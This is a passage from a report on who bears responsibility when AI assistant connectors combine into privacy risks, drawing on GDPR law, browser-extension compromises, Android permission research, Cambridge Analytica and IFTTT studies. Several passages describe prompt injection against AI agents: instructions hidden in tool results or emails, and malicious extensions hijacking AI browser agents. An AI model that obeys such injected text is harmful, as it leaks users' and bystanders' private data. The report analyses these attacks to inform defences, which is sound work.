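One of the confirmed chains shows how a combined risk can be left with no one taking responsibility for it. A popular server for controlling a web browser had tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. Together, they could send a private file from the user's computer to an outside website. When Zha and colleagues reported this, the vendor replied that it fell outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, an update changed how the server handled uploads and closed the gap.

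In that case, one vendor owned all three tools and could fix them. If three companies had owned them, each could have given the same first answer with more justification. The company with the upload tool, for example, might reasonably say that its tool is meant to upload files.

The contracts don't fill this gap. OpenAI leaves the data an app receives to the app provider's privacy policy, and its general terms treat third-party services as the responsibility of those who run them. For consumers outside Europe, the terms have capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, whichever is higher. Under that limit, a person on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, even if a leak cost them more.

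Open-source developers usually accept no liability. ClawHub's own software, for example, uses the MIT licence, according to *ClawHub Security Signals*. This widely used licence offers software "as is" and disclaims the author's liability. It would be hard to expect a volunteer who gives away a calendar connector to accept liability for it, and many people would stop publishing if they had to insure against every use.

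Under these terms, the connector developer is responsible for the connector at most, and the assistant's maker disclaims responsibility for it. The user accepts both sets of terms and is the only person who chose the combination, usually without any document that describes it.

Courts can strike out such terms if they are unfair under EU or UK consumer law. A contract between a user and OpenAI also doesn't bind the user's friends, whose messages the assistant may have read. But no court appears to have decided how these limits apply to harm that arises only from a combination of connectors.

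### Controllers and processors

Data protection law assigns duties by role, whatever the contracts call the parties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. The UK kept the same definitions after leaving the EU.

The roles of controller and processor fit a payroll service well. An employer decides to pay its staff and instructs a payroll company to do it, so the employer is the controller and the payroll company is the processor. A business that gives its employees ChatGPT can often use a similar arrangement, with a contract that limits OpenAI to acting on the business's instructions.

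A personal assistant is a less clear case. Suppose a user asks an assistant to order a birthday present for a friend. The assistant finds the friend's address in an old email that also mentions a recent operation, and sends both details to a shop.

- **The user** chose the purpose, but the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. Buying a present for a friend very probably qualifies.
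- **The assistant's maker** built the system that selected the data. OpenAI describes itself as a controller for European consumers' data, though the user might seem to be the one giving instructions.
- **The mail provider** released a message to an app that the user had authorised.
- **The shop** becomes a controller for the details it receives and keeps, but it never asked about the operation.

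The household exception protects the user but not the companies that supply the means of processing data. On this reading, the assistant's maker is the party most likely to answer for the unnecessary medical detail. The maker could reply that it had no reason to want this detail and that its model made a mistake in carrying out the user's request. Regulators might not accept this, because the GDPR also requires controllers to design systems that use no more data than necessary. No court or regulator appears to have decided this point for a personal assistant.

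The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Fashion ID* (2019), about an older technology, offers some guidance. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting and sending the data, but that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

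By analogy, an assistant's maker and a connector's developer could be joint controllers for the transfer of data between them. The comparison is imperfect because the shop chose to install the button, whereas the user chooses the connectors. It is stronger when the maker recommends a connector or when its model selects the data to send. The ruling would help less with a chain of three connectors because it divides responsibility by stage, which might leave each developer responsible only for its own step.

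Joint responsibility would help a victim. If several controllers take part in the same unlawful use of data and are responsible for the damage, the GDPR lets the victim claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then recover the others' shares of the compensation. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The victim still has to show that somebody broke the law, which is hard when every connector has worked as described.

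OpenClaw raises a different problem because people can run it themselves. Jin and colleagues observe that privacy then depends largely on how the person sets it up, rather than on one provider's practices. They describe a shared assistant in a laboratory, where one student mentions a medical appointment and the assistant later uses this when another student asks when everyone is free. The laboratory would probably be a controller, since it is an organisation.

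If an assistant shared by friends at home leaked private information, the household exception in data protection law might cover all of them. A developer who only publishes code and never receives any data is probably neither a controller nor a processor. The company that runs the language model may still have duties for the text it processes. If it has none, there could be nobody answerable for the leak under data protection law.

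### Product liability and the regulators

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to addressing combined risk. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it, including connected ones. A company that advertises an assistant that works across thousands of apps would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee people combining them.

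The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It could apply to an assistant that deleted a family's photographs. It probably would not apply to the leak of Mac's balances, because the data stayed intact and embarrassment is not an injury, although a medically recognised psychological illness would be. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside any business, which would exclude many small connectors.

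Regulators have so far issued guidance on combinations, but no rulings. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. It also listed uncertainty about who is a controller and who is a processor as one risk of agents with many suppliers, but did not say how to divide responsibility in a particular case.

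In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to run OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. Someone who follows this advice avoids much of the risk but gives up most of what a personal assistant is for. The warning doesn't settle who should compensate a person who ignored it, or a friend who never had the choice.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. In January 2026, its standards agency, NIST, asked for evidence on how to secure AI agents. NIST cannot decide who is liable, but courts sometimes use published standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If a standard called for makers to check connectors as a set, a user in Mac's position could cite that specific provision.

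## What happened when browser extensions accumulated permissions?

Personal assistants are too new for anyone to know what happens to a connector five years after a user approves it, but browser extensions have a longer record. An extension is a small program, usually from a third party, that adds a feature to a web browser, such as ad blocking or grammar checking. People approve an extension once, when they install it, and may leave it in place for years. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, counted 124,094 extensions in Google's store for the Chrome browser in February 2023.

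### How an extension gets access to websites

Every Chrome extension has a manifest, a file where the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. Some permissions cover browser functions such as bookmarks, and others, called host permissions, cover websites. According to Google's documentation, an extension with permission for a site can run its own script in the site's pages, monitor the network traffic and read the site's cookies. Cookies often keep a user signed in, so a stolen one can be nearly as useful as a password until the session ends.

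An extension's developer can request access to one site, several sites or all sites. For all sites, Chrome warns users that the extension can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", as Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* explains. That includes the mail, bank and chatbot pages they open. Like an assistant in a logged-in browser, the extension needs no access token to read them. Many useful extensions need this much access, including ad blockers, which have to work on every site. The warning describes everything the permission allows, so users see the same warning for an honest ad blocker and for an extension that copies bank statements.

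Chrome installs extension updates automatically. If a new version needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But Oliver Dunk explained in Lobanov's thread *Extension new permissions* (2025), on a mailing list for extension developers, that Chrome shows no prompt if the user has already agreed to broader access. An extension with access to all sites can therefore start reading chatbot conversations without requesting a new permission.

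An extension can also change owners, and the buyer gets its existing users along with the permissions they granted to the seller. In 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, which paused unused tabs for about two million people, sold it to an unnamed buyer. Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021.

Time therefore adds to the risk much as extra connectors do. If each extension had a 1 per cent chance per year of turning harmful, independently of the others, a person who kept ten for five years would have a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of having at least one turn harmful. The true yearly rate is unknown, but a user who judges each extension only when installing it ignores most of this risk.

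### Honest extensions with bugs

Google designed Chrome's extension system, introduced in 2009, to limit the damage from honest developers' mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) tested how well it worked. The researchers took the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones from June 2011, watched their network traffic, read their code and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. The popular extensions were no safer, as 22 of them had a flaw, compared with 18 of the random ones.

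One defence worked very well. Chrome keeps a website's code apart from the script that an extension runs in the same page, so the site cannot tamper with the script directly. Only three of the 100 extensions had a flaw in that script.

Permissions also helped, but less. In 27 extensions, a flaw in the privileged core would have given an attacker all of that extension's powers. Without a permission system, the attacker would have gained all of the browser's privileges. With it, 12 of the 27 still exposed all websites, eight exposed private data such as browsing history or a few sensitive sites, three exposed something minor and four exposed nothing. Permissions limit the harm when an extension fails, provided the developer requested narrow ones.

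Voluntary good practice was less reliable. Thirty-one extensions had flaws that their developers could have avoided by following two simple rules. Carlini and colleagues reached the developers of 32 vulnerable extensions, and 19 fixed the flaws completely, but several of the developers had introduced new flaws. The researchers calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading code would prevent 47 of the 50 most serious vulnerabilities. Banning one of these practices would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions until their developers moved some code into separate files, but none would have needed a major redesign. Partly because of this study, Google then made such restrictions mandatory for extensions that used newer Chrome features.

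The study excluded malicious extensions, as did Google's threat model. Heule and colleagues (2015) argued that this was a fundamental shortcoming, because Chrome could not stop a malicious extension from leaking the data it was allowed to read.

### Firefox extensions that could use each other's abilities

Traditional Firefox extensions had a problem much closer to combined risk, because they all ran in one shared space where any extension could call another's functions or change its values. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed that a new extension with no suspicious code of its own could borrow sensitive abilities, such as access to files or the network, from legitimate extensions the user already had. The paper describes this as a confused-deputy attack, the pattern Hardy had identified at Tymshare.

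They also stated the condition for an attack formally. Let *E* be the set of installed extensions, *C*ₑ the abilities that extension *e* exposes to others, and *A* the abilities an attack needs. The attack is possible if

*A* ⊆ ⋃ *C*ₑ, taken over every *e* in *E*.

The right-hand side is the union of everything the installed extensions expose, so a reviewer who reads only the new extension cannot check the condition. Buyukkayhan and colleagues add that one exposed ability was often enough to do damage without being combined with others.

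The researchers wrote a program that traced paths from the shared space to sensitive browser functions, then tested it on the ten most popular extensions and a random sample of 323 from the top 2,000. Nine of the top ten were exploitable, and SecurityWeek reported that the exception was Adblock Plus. The researchers also submitted an extension that connected to a popular security add-on in this way but carried no harmful payload. It passed Mozilla's review, which included people reading the code. They call this result anecdotal because they submitted only one extension.

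Mozilla had already developed a safer format that kept extensions apart, but it was optional, and only 12 per cent of the top 2,000 extensions used it in October 2014. The problem lasted until November 2017, when Firefox stopped running extensions in the old format. Current Firefox extensions no longer share that space, so they cannot directly call each other's functions. Two of them can still affect each other indirectly if both have permission to alter the same web page.

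### How long harmful extensions stayed in Chrome's store

Hsu and colleagues studied Chrome's store through ChromeStats, an outside archive that has recorded the store's contents daily since July 2020. They collected 26,014 extensions with known problems. Google had removed most of these for malware or policy violations between July 2020 and May 2023. The other 184 came from an earlier study of vulnerable extensions.

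| Group | Extensions | Without any rating | Median rating, if rated | Median number of browser permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10,426 | 52% | 4.997 | 4 |
| Policy violation | 15,404 | 59% | 5 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 184 | 47% | 4.571 | 4 |
| No known problem | 226,762 | 32% | 5 | 1 |

The malware had almost perfect ratings, so a high rating was of little use to someone deciding whether to install an extension. The number of permissions was somewhat more useful. However, malicious extensions tended to list many separate Google addresses rather than request access to all websites. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the extensions' developers wanted to avoid the closer review that a request for all sites brings.

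On average, malware had stayed in the store for 380 days between its last update and its removal, and the vulnerable versions for 1,248 days. One extension, TeleApp, had gone 8.5 years without an update when Google found malware in it, and outliers like this raise the average. Hsu and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But the figures could also be too high, because older extensions could load code from outside the store, so some may have turned harmful long after their last update.

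The headline figure of 346 million users is also only a rough estimate of how many people were affected. Hsu and colleagues added up each extension's user count, mostly at the time of removal, so a person with three bad extensions is counted three times. The store counts only browsers active in the previous week, which leaves out people who had already uninstalled the extension. The number of different people affected could therefore be much lower or somewhat higher.

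Techzine's *'Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store'* reported Google's response that less than 1 per cent of extensions contain malware. The share in the study's data is about 4 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the study's figure covers nearly three years of removals, while Google was describing the store at one moment.

Updates were risky, but they were also too rare. About 60 per cent of extensions had never been updated, and half of those disclosed as vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. A user who blocked all updates to avoid a malicious one would also miss security fixes.

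Hsu and colleagues also found two extensions with identical code, one malicious and one harmless. The harmless one lacked two permissions that the malicious code needed, so part of its code could not run. Adding those permissions in an update would have made it malicious too.

### The Cyberhaven compromise

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from moving company data to places it should not go. On 24 December 2024, an attacker tricked a Cyberhaven employee into granting access to an outside app. According to Cyberhaven's preliminary analysis (2024), the employee approved the app on Google's genuine authorisation page. The attacker did not obtain the employee's password, and the approval did not trigger two-step login. This access let the attacker publish in the Chrome store as Cyberhaven.

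The attacker uploaded a copy of the real extension with malicious code added, and it passed the store's security review. Browsers then installed it as a routine update. Ting (2024) reports in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the code was active for a little over 25 hours, from 1:32 a.m. on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. the next day. The code looked for people logged in to Facebook and collected their cookies, access tokens and advertising account details.

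One employee's mistaken approval of an outside app exposed customers who had done nothing wrong. They had chosen a security product and kept it up to date. The employee's grant to the app and the customers' grants to the extension were separate decisions, but the attacker could use the grants together.

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton investigated the attack and linked it to a wider campaign. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, may have been compromised. Not all of those users would have lost data, since the malicious code in Cyberhaven's extension, at least, acted only on certain sites. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* lists several AI assistants among the affected extensions. Ting's first statement also mentioned AI platforms as targets. On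 a very small share of machines, Cyberhaven later found settings that named ChatGPT addresses, but the code could not send any data with those settings.

Afterwards, Cyberhaven stopped employees from authorising outside apps without its security team's approval and removed its developers' standing access to the store. It also planned to let customers control when they receive updates.

### Extensions that began to collect chatbot conversations

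In the next case, the publisher itself changed the extension. Urban VPN Proxy, a free service that promises private browsing, had over six million Chrome users, a 4.7 rating and a "Featured" badge from Google. In December 2025, Koi reported that version 5.5.0, released on 9 July, had begun copying users' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, along with the answers, and sending them to the publisher's servers. This continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

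Koi found the same code in three more of the publisher's products. The four products make eight extensions when the Chrome and Edge versions are counted separately. Together they have just over eight million users, though people with more than one extension are counted more than once. Koi sells tools for detecting such extensions, but its report identifies the versions and quotes the publisher's policy, both of which others could check. The publisher did not respond to questions from the trade press, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*.

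The publisher had disclosed part of this. New users saw a consent screen that mentioned "ChatAI communication" and presented the collection as protection. The publisher said in its privacy policy that it disclosed prompts for marketing analytics and shared browsing data with an affiliate, BIScience, which Koi describes as a data broker. Yet it declared on the Chrome store page that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before July received the new version automatically and never saw the revised consent screen.

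Users had accepted a VPN that handled their browsing when it did not yet record their chats. The permissions they originally granted must have been broad enough to cover the change, at least by the standard Chrome uses for its prompts. Someone who checked the extension carefully in June would have found no chat recording.

Google's rules already prohibited selling user data to data brokers, but the extensions stayed in the Chrome store for about five months after the update. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reports that they were gone by 18 December but that the Edge versions were still available.

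Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes a later case, in which two extensions posed as AI productivity tools and secretly collected ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations. One also had a "Featured" badge. Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (August 2026) identifies a campaign that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

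### What browser makers changed, and whether it helped

An extension can lose many users when an update makes Chrome ask them to approve new permissions. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an extension that lost 50,000 users within days of such an update, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Some users had presumably refused the new permission, while others may never have noticed that Chrome had switched the extension off. The prompt also gives developers a reason to request wide access at the start, so that they can add features later without losing users. Google has tried to counter this by requiring extensions, since October 2019, to use the narrowest permissions that work.

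Since Chrome 70 (2018), users have also been able to limit an extension's access to certain sites, or to when they click on it. A VPN or grammar checker limited this way could not read a chatbot page the user had left out. That should greatly reduce the harm from a hostile update, but Google does not appear to have published how many people use the setting. Users can change it only after installation, when they have already accepted the wider access.

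Manifest V3, a new version of the extension format that Google released in late 2020, requires developers to put all their code in the package they submit, so an extension can no longer fetch new code from an outside server after review. It also replaced permanently running background pages with service workers, which start when needed. Adoption was slow, and about 62 per cent of extensions still used the previous version in July 2023. Google finished switching that version off for Chrome users in 2025.

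Manifest V3 makes a review more meaningful, because the code that Google examines is the code that runs until the next update. The Urban VPN and Cyberhaven cases show how much depends on the review catching harmful code. Urban VPN's extension sent out the conversations through a service worker, so it was using Manifest V3 when it collected them. The malicious Cyberhaven version, which probably used Manifest V3 too, did not need to fetch new code, because it downloaded settings that specified which website the approved code should target. Manifest V3 still lets an extension request access to every site.

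None of the studies here compares similar extensions before and after Manifest V3, so its effect on the amount of malware is unknown. The evidence is better for two other defenses. Separating extensions in Firefox removed one type of attack by design, and Carlini and colleagues directly tested Chrome's separation of websites from extension scripts.

In *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, Walton (2026) announced Google's latest change. From 1 August 2026, an extension may collect only data that is strictly necessary for its one disclosed purpose. Developers must also tell existing users when they change how they handle data. Both rules would have applied to Urban VPN's July update. But the earlier ban on selling to data brokers covered much of the same conduct, which became known only because an outside company exposed it.

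### How far the comparison with connectors holds

Connectors share the weakness behind most of these cases. A user approves a program once, and whoever controls the developer's account can change it afterwards. Outsiders may find such a change harder to detect in a connector. An extension's code is on the user's computer, so Koi could compare versions and date the change to 9 July. If a connector runs on its developer's server, researchers can't inspect the code or tell when it changed. Ratings and badges in a connector directory deserve little more trust than those in Chrome's store did.

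A single connector usually has less access than a browser extension with permission for all sites. Such an extension can read the user's mail, bank and chats by itself, whereas a mail connector can read only mail unless the assistant brings it other data. Phone apps also usually ask for access to particular functions, such as contacts or location. An assistant with 30 connectors has access much closer to the extension's, but the user has approved 30 narrow requests and may never have seen a warning about "all your data". A person whose assistant works in the browser is exposed through both connectors and extensions. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate five AI browser agents, including Claude in Chrome.

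Extensions are least comparable to assistants in how they handle text. Unlike a language model, an ordinary extension does not take instructions from the text it reads. A website can take control of an extension only through a bug, and Carlini and colleagues traced nearly all the worst bugs to two coding practices. Assistant developers have no equivalent practice to ban, because they want the model to read text and act on what is relevant. An attacker may therefore only need to send an email, whereas the attacker in the Firefox study first had to persuade the user to install something.

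The extension record also contains little evidence about harm without an attacker. Almost all of the recorded cases involve a dishonest publisher, an intruder or a programming error, but Shane Mac's bank balances appear to have reached Slack without any of these.

Mozilla could separate its extensions with fairly little inconvenience to users, because few people needed an advertisement blocker to work with a video downloader. But people connect a calendar and a mailbox to the same assistant because they want it to use them together, and complete separation would remove much of that benefit.

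## What happened when phone apps and linked accounts accumulated permissions?

Phone makers isolated apps from each other from the start and gave each one its own permissions. But apps could still pass requests and data to each other, and the permissions a person granted to dozens of apps added up to broad access that the person never saw in one place. Over about ten years, Google and Apple changed when phones ask for permission and how long it lasts. The closest precedent for today's connectors is outside apps that link to online accounts. Companies that allowed these apps made similar changes, in Facebook's case after a scandal.

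### From a list at installation to a request in use

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. The user had to accept all of them or do without the app. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and other researchers found that most people paid no attention to these lists.

Apple's iOS instead asked for permission at the moment of use, but at first it did so for location and not for contacts, which apps could read without asking. In February 2012 it emerged that Path, a social network, was copying users' address books to its own servers. Apple added permission requests for contacts, calendars and photos that September.

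Android 6.0, released in October 2015, had apps request permissions at the time of use and let people refuse them one by one. This applied only to apps that developers had prepared for the change. Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017), in *Intra-Library Collusion*, examined about 15,000 apps with more than a million downloads each and found that roughly 60 per cent still used the old system. Developers had updated 64 per cent of those apps since the new system came out, on average almost a year after its release, so neglect does not explain the delay. Taylor and colleagues concluded that many developers had little incentive to switch. Google ended the delay in 2018, when its store stopped accepting new apps and updates built for the old system.

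The next problem was that an app with permission to use location could use it at any time. Android 10 (2019) added the option of sharing location only while an app is in use. *11 Weeks of Android* (D'Silva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) reports that users chose this option more than half the time. Android 10 also began to remind people when an app had checked their location in the background. Of the users who responded to a reminder, over 75 per cent reduced or removed the app's access. That figure excludes people who ignored the reminder, so it probably overstates the share of users who objected, but it does show that many people had been granting more access than they wanted to.

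Google cited the first of these results as its reason for tightening permissions further. Android 11 (2020) lets users grant access to the camera, microphone or location "only this time", as iOS had done for location a year earlier. If a user refuses a permission twice, the app can no longer show the request, according to Google's Android Developers site. An app that wants location in the background must send the user to the phone's settings to allow it, and its developer needs Google's approval. Google's figures show that users wanted narrower choices, but they predate one-time grants, so they don't measure how well those grants work.

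### Permissions that expire

One-time grants don't remove old permissions from apps that people have stopped using. D'Silva and colleagues reported that most users install over 60 apps but regularly use only a third of them. Android 11 therefore began withdrawing an app's sensitive permissions after a long period without use, which 9to5Google reported as three months or more. The app can ask for them again when the user next opens it.

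Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend permission auto-reset to phones running Android 6 to 10, starting that December. The feature is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. Users have to turn it on themselves for older apps, which may be the ones they have forgotten. Apps that work mainly in the background can also ask the user to exempt them. Visontay and Jiang don't report how many permissions the feature had removed or compare harm before and after.

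### What apps could do together

None of these changes dealt with apps that help each other. In 2011, Felt, Wang and colleagues described one form of this in *Permission Re-Delegation*, where an app with a permission carries out a task for an app that lacks it. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The user has approved both apps, but never approved the app without the permission for that task.

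Felt and colleagues surveyed 872 Android apps: the 16 that came with the phone, 756 popular free ones and 100 popular paid ones. They found that 320 apps (37 per cent) held permissions and also accepted requests from other apps in the background. Other apps might be able to misuse those permissions, but the survey did not prove that they could. The researchers then searched the built-in apps for flaws and confirmed 15 in five apps. One flaw let any app use the phone's settings program to switch Wi-Fi or location tracking on or off without the user seeing anything. Google confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

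Felt and colleagues also built a defence. When a deputy *D* receives a request from an app *R*, the phone cuts the deputy's permissions to those that both apps hold:

*P*(*D*) becomes *P*(*D*) ∩ *P*(*R*).

When a game that lacks permission to read contacts and send texts makes a request to a messaging app that has both permissions, the messaging app can't use either one while serving the game. The rule also applies along a chain of apps, so the game can't get around it by going through a third app.

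The defence blocked every attack that Felt and colleagues had found, but it deliberately leaves one route open. An app that asks another app for something keeps its full permissions when the answer arrives, even if the answer comes from an app with fewer permissions. Felt and colleagues knew that a hostile answer could cause harm, but they accepted the risk because many apps would otherwise stop working and because they thought such attacks uncommon. These attacks are common against language models, because injected instructions often arrive in tool results, which are answers of this kind. If the same rule were applied to tool results, an assistant would lose nearly all its permissions after reading one email from a stranger.

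Apps can also pass data to each other. In *Collusive Data Leak and More*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017) traced possible data flows among 100,206 apps from Google's store. They looked for apps that receive data they have no permission to read, and for apps that pass on the data they receive.

| What the receiving app could do | Sending apps | Receiving apps | Pairs of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get data it had no permission for, and pass it on | 33 | 1,792 | 16,712 |
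| Get data it had no permission for, with no onward flow found | 62 | 44,514 | 1,032,321 |
| Get data it was already allowed to read, and pass it on | 21 | 1,040 | 6,783 |

The largest group has over a million pairs but only 62 sending apps, each with an average of more than 16,000 possible receivers. The senders broadcast a general request, such as "share this text", and any app that declares it can handle such requests may receive the data. Fixing the 62 senders would remove all of those pairs, while reviewing the receivers would mean checking 44,514 apps that may not be flawed.

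The count of a million pairs is a poor measure of how much data leaked. The researchers paired apps from the store, whether or not anyone had both installed on the same phone. "Passing on" usually meant writing to the phone's own log or storage. When they counted only flows that left the phone through the web or a text message, about 340 pairs remained out of some 23,500. They read the code of ten pairs by hand and found that in five of them the receiving app could not have processed the data it was sent. They could not tell deliberate collusion from careless programming.

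A third route needs no contact between apps. Developers often include ready-made code from another company, called a library, for example to show advertisements. The library gets all the permissions of the app that contains it. If the same library is in a map app with access to location and a chat app with access to contacts, its maker can collect both and combine the data on its own servers. Taylor and colleagues checked for this using lists of the apps installed on 30,444 phones. On 57.6 per cent of the phones, at least one library had more permissions across several apps than in any one app. The gain was usually one extra permission.

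The problem was also growing. Taylor and colleagues repeated the calculation with versions of the same apps from about two and a half years earlier. The share of phones with two or more such libraries was 21.5 per cent with the older versions and 35.5 per cent with the newer ones. This was a measure of what library makers could do, and the researchers did not observe any of them combining the data, which would happen out of sight on a company's servers. They also assumed that users had granted every permission an app listed, which overstates the access on newer phones.

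In April 2021, Apple began requiring iOS apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Few other permission requests cover combining data rather than access to a single source, though Apple's applies to little besides tracking for advertising.

### Facebook and the friends who never agreed

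With a linked account, an online service holds the data instead of the phone. Facebook opened its platform to outside apps in 2007. For several years, a person who connected an app could give it access to their friends' data as well as their own, unless the friends had changed a setting that few knew about.

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, released a personality quiz that used this access. About 270,000 people installed it. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, or about 320 for each person who installed the quiz. Cambridge Analytica put the total at 30 million. Even by that count, fewer than one in a hundred of those affected had agreed to give the quiz access.

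The access worked as Facebook had designed it, but only a rule controlled where the data went next, and that rule failed. Facebook learned of the transfer from press reports in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but had no way to check that this had happened. In March 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in a case that covered this and other privacy failures.

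Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would end most access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. The change stopped new collection but could not retrieve the data apps already had. After the scandal, Facebook also promised to cut off any app that a person had not used for three months. In July 2020 it admitted that about 5,000 developers had kept receiving data about people beyond that limit. In one example, someone used a fitness app to invite friends to a workout, and Facebook failed to notice that some of those friends had not opened the app in months.

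### Google's restrictions on Gmail

Google reviewed third-party access to Google accounts in 2018. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of some companies with access to Gmail had read users' messages while developing their products. Users had granted access to their mailboxes, but many probably expected only software to read them.

In October 2018, Google announced new rules for apps that read Gmail. From January 2019, it allowed access only to certain kinds of app, chiefly mail programs, backup services and productivity tools. It banned them from using the messages for advertising and limited when a human may read them. Developers who keep the data on their own servers have to pass an outside security assessment, which Google expected to cost from $15,000 to $75,000 or more. Google also began to show users each requested permission separately, so they could accept one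 and refuse another.

These rules tie a scope to a purpose, which an access token cannot do by itself, so Google has to judge the purpose in a review and then rely on the developer to keep to it. This burdens small developers because, unlike a company with many customers, one person with a free tool usually cannot pay for an assessment.

At the end of March 2019, the service IFTTT (short for "if this then that") stopped offering rules that start when a Gmail message arrives, but its users could still send mail through Gmail. In Willison's terms, IFTTT lost a source of private data and untrusted content but kept a way to send data out.

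### Rules that join two accounts

IFTTT lets people connect accounts and devices with rules that pair a trigger, such as a new photo on the user's phone, with an action, such as saving the photo to online storage. IFTTT says it has over 30 million users and works with more than 1,000 apps and devices. Like a personal AI assistant, it has access to many accounts and moves data between them, but the user decides in advance which trigger leads to which action.

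In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined how many of these rules are risky. They used a collection compiled by Ur and other researchers, took the 19,323 distinct rules that users had published by May 2016, and gave each trigger and action one or more labels of two kinds.

The secrecy label records who can find out about an event. It can be private, open to people nearby, open to a limited group online, or public. A rule breaks secrecy if it carries information to a wider audience, for example by adding every new photo from a phone's front camera to a public album. A rule also breaks secrecy if it moves information between people nearby and the limited group online, since neither group includes the other.

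The integrity label records who can cause an event, from only the user to anyone. A rule violates integrity if it lets people with less authority trigger something that only people with more authority should control. For example, one rule posts a new status on the user's Facebook page whenever a friend tags the user in a photo. The friend can therefore trigger a post on the user's behalf without having permission to write one.

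By these tests, 49.9 per cent of the rules were potentially unsafe: 22.9 per cent had only integrity problems, 16.7 per cent had only secrecy problems and 10.3 per cent had both. Some labels depended on facts the researchers did not have, such as whether a storage folder is shared. The figure falls to 37.0 per cent if it includes only rules that were unsafe under every possible label. Popular rules were no safer than others.

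Harm could occur without an attacker. Surbatovich and colleagues imagine a traveller who sets up a rule to publish every photo from a road trip, forgets about the rule, and later takes a photo of a passport, which the rule also publishes.

One rule can also trigger another. In one pair, the first rule saves any photo that a friend tags the user in, and the second publishes every newly saved photo. Together they let a friend publish pictures in the user's name, which neither rule allows alone. The researchers had no data on which rules real people use together, so they simulated users by drawing sets of rules. Sets of 30 contained between one and two such chains on average, and more than half of the chains included an unsafe rule. Almost no chain was longer than two rules.

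The 50 per cent figure was a poor measure of danger. Several of the same researchers tested it on 743 rules belonging to 28 real users in Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* The automatic check, with improved labels, flagged 57 per cent of the rules. The researchers then read the rules' titles, considered what each rule was for, and found that just over 3 per cent of all the rules could realistically expose a secret and 8.6 per cent carried a serious integrity risk.

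Most of the difference came from context. The check had treated online folders as possibly shared, but every participant whom Cobb and colleagues asked about such a folder said it was private. Many rules that "send an email" sent it to the user. Nearly two thirds of the integrity problems could only result in a new line in a log or a notification, such as a low-battery alert, which is still useful when someone else has drained the battery.

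The lower figures have weaknesses too. The participants came from online forums for home automation, 27 of the 28 were men, and they probably understood their rules better than most users would. About two thirds of the rules behind the 8.6 per cent were included because they start an automation in another service. The researchers could not see what happened next, so the true share could be well below 8.6 per cent.

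Cobb and colleagues also found that many rules recorded the movements of family, visitors or neighbours, who might not know about the rules. The labels did not capture this risk. Such a rule can pass both tests because the information goes only to the person who set it up.

Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, found that IFTTT's access tokens allowed far more than its rules did. For example, IFTTT left out an action for deleting Google Drive files because of the danger, but its Google Drive token could still delete them. The tokens often lasted a long time, and IFTTT held them for all of its then 11 million users, so one break-in could have exposed everyone.

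Their remedy was a separate token for each rule. It permits only that rule's action, and only if the service behind the trigger confirms that the trigger recently occurred. A small program on the user's device obtains these tokens, so the user sees no more approval screens than before. In tests, this added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and cut the number of rules the system could handle by 2.5 per cent.

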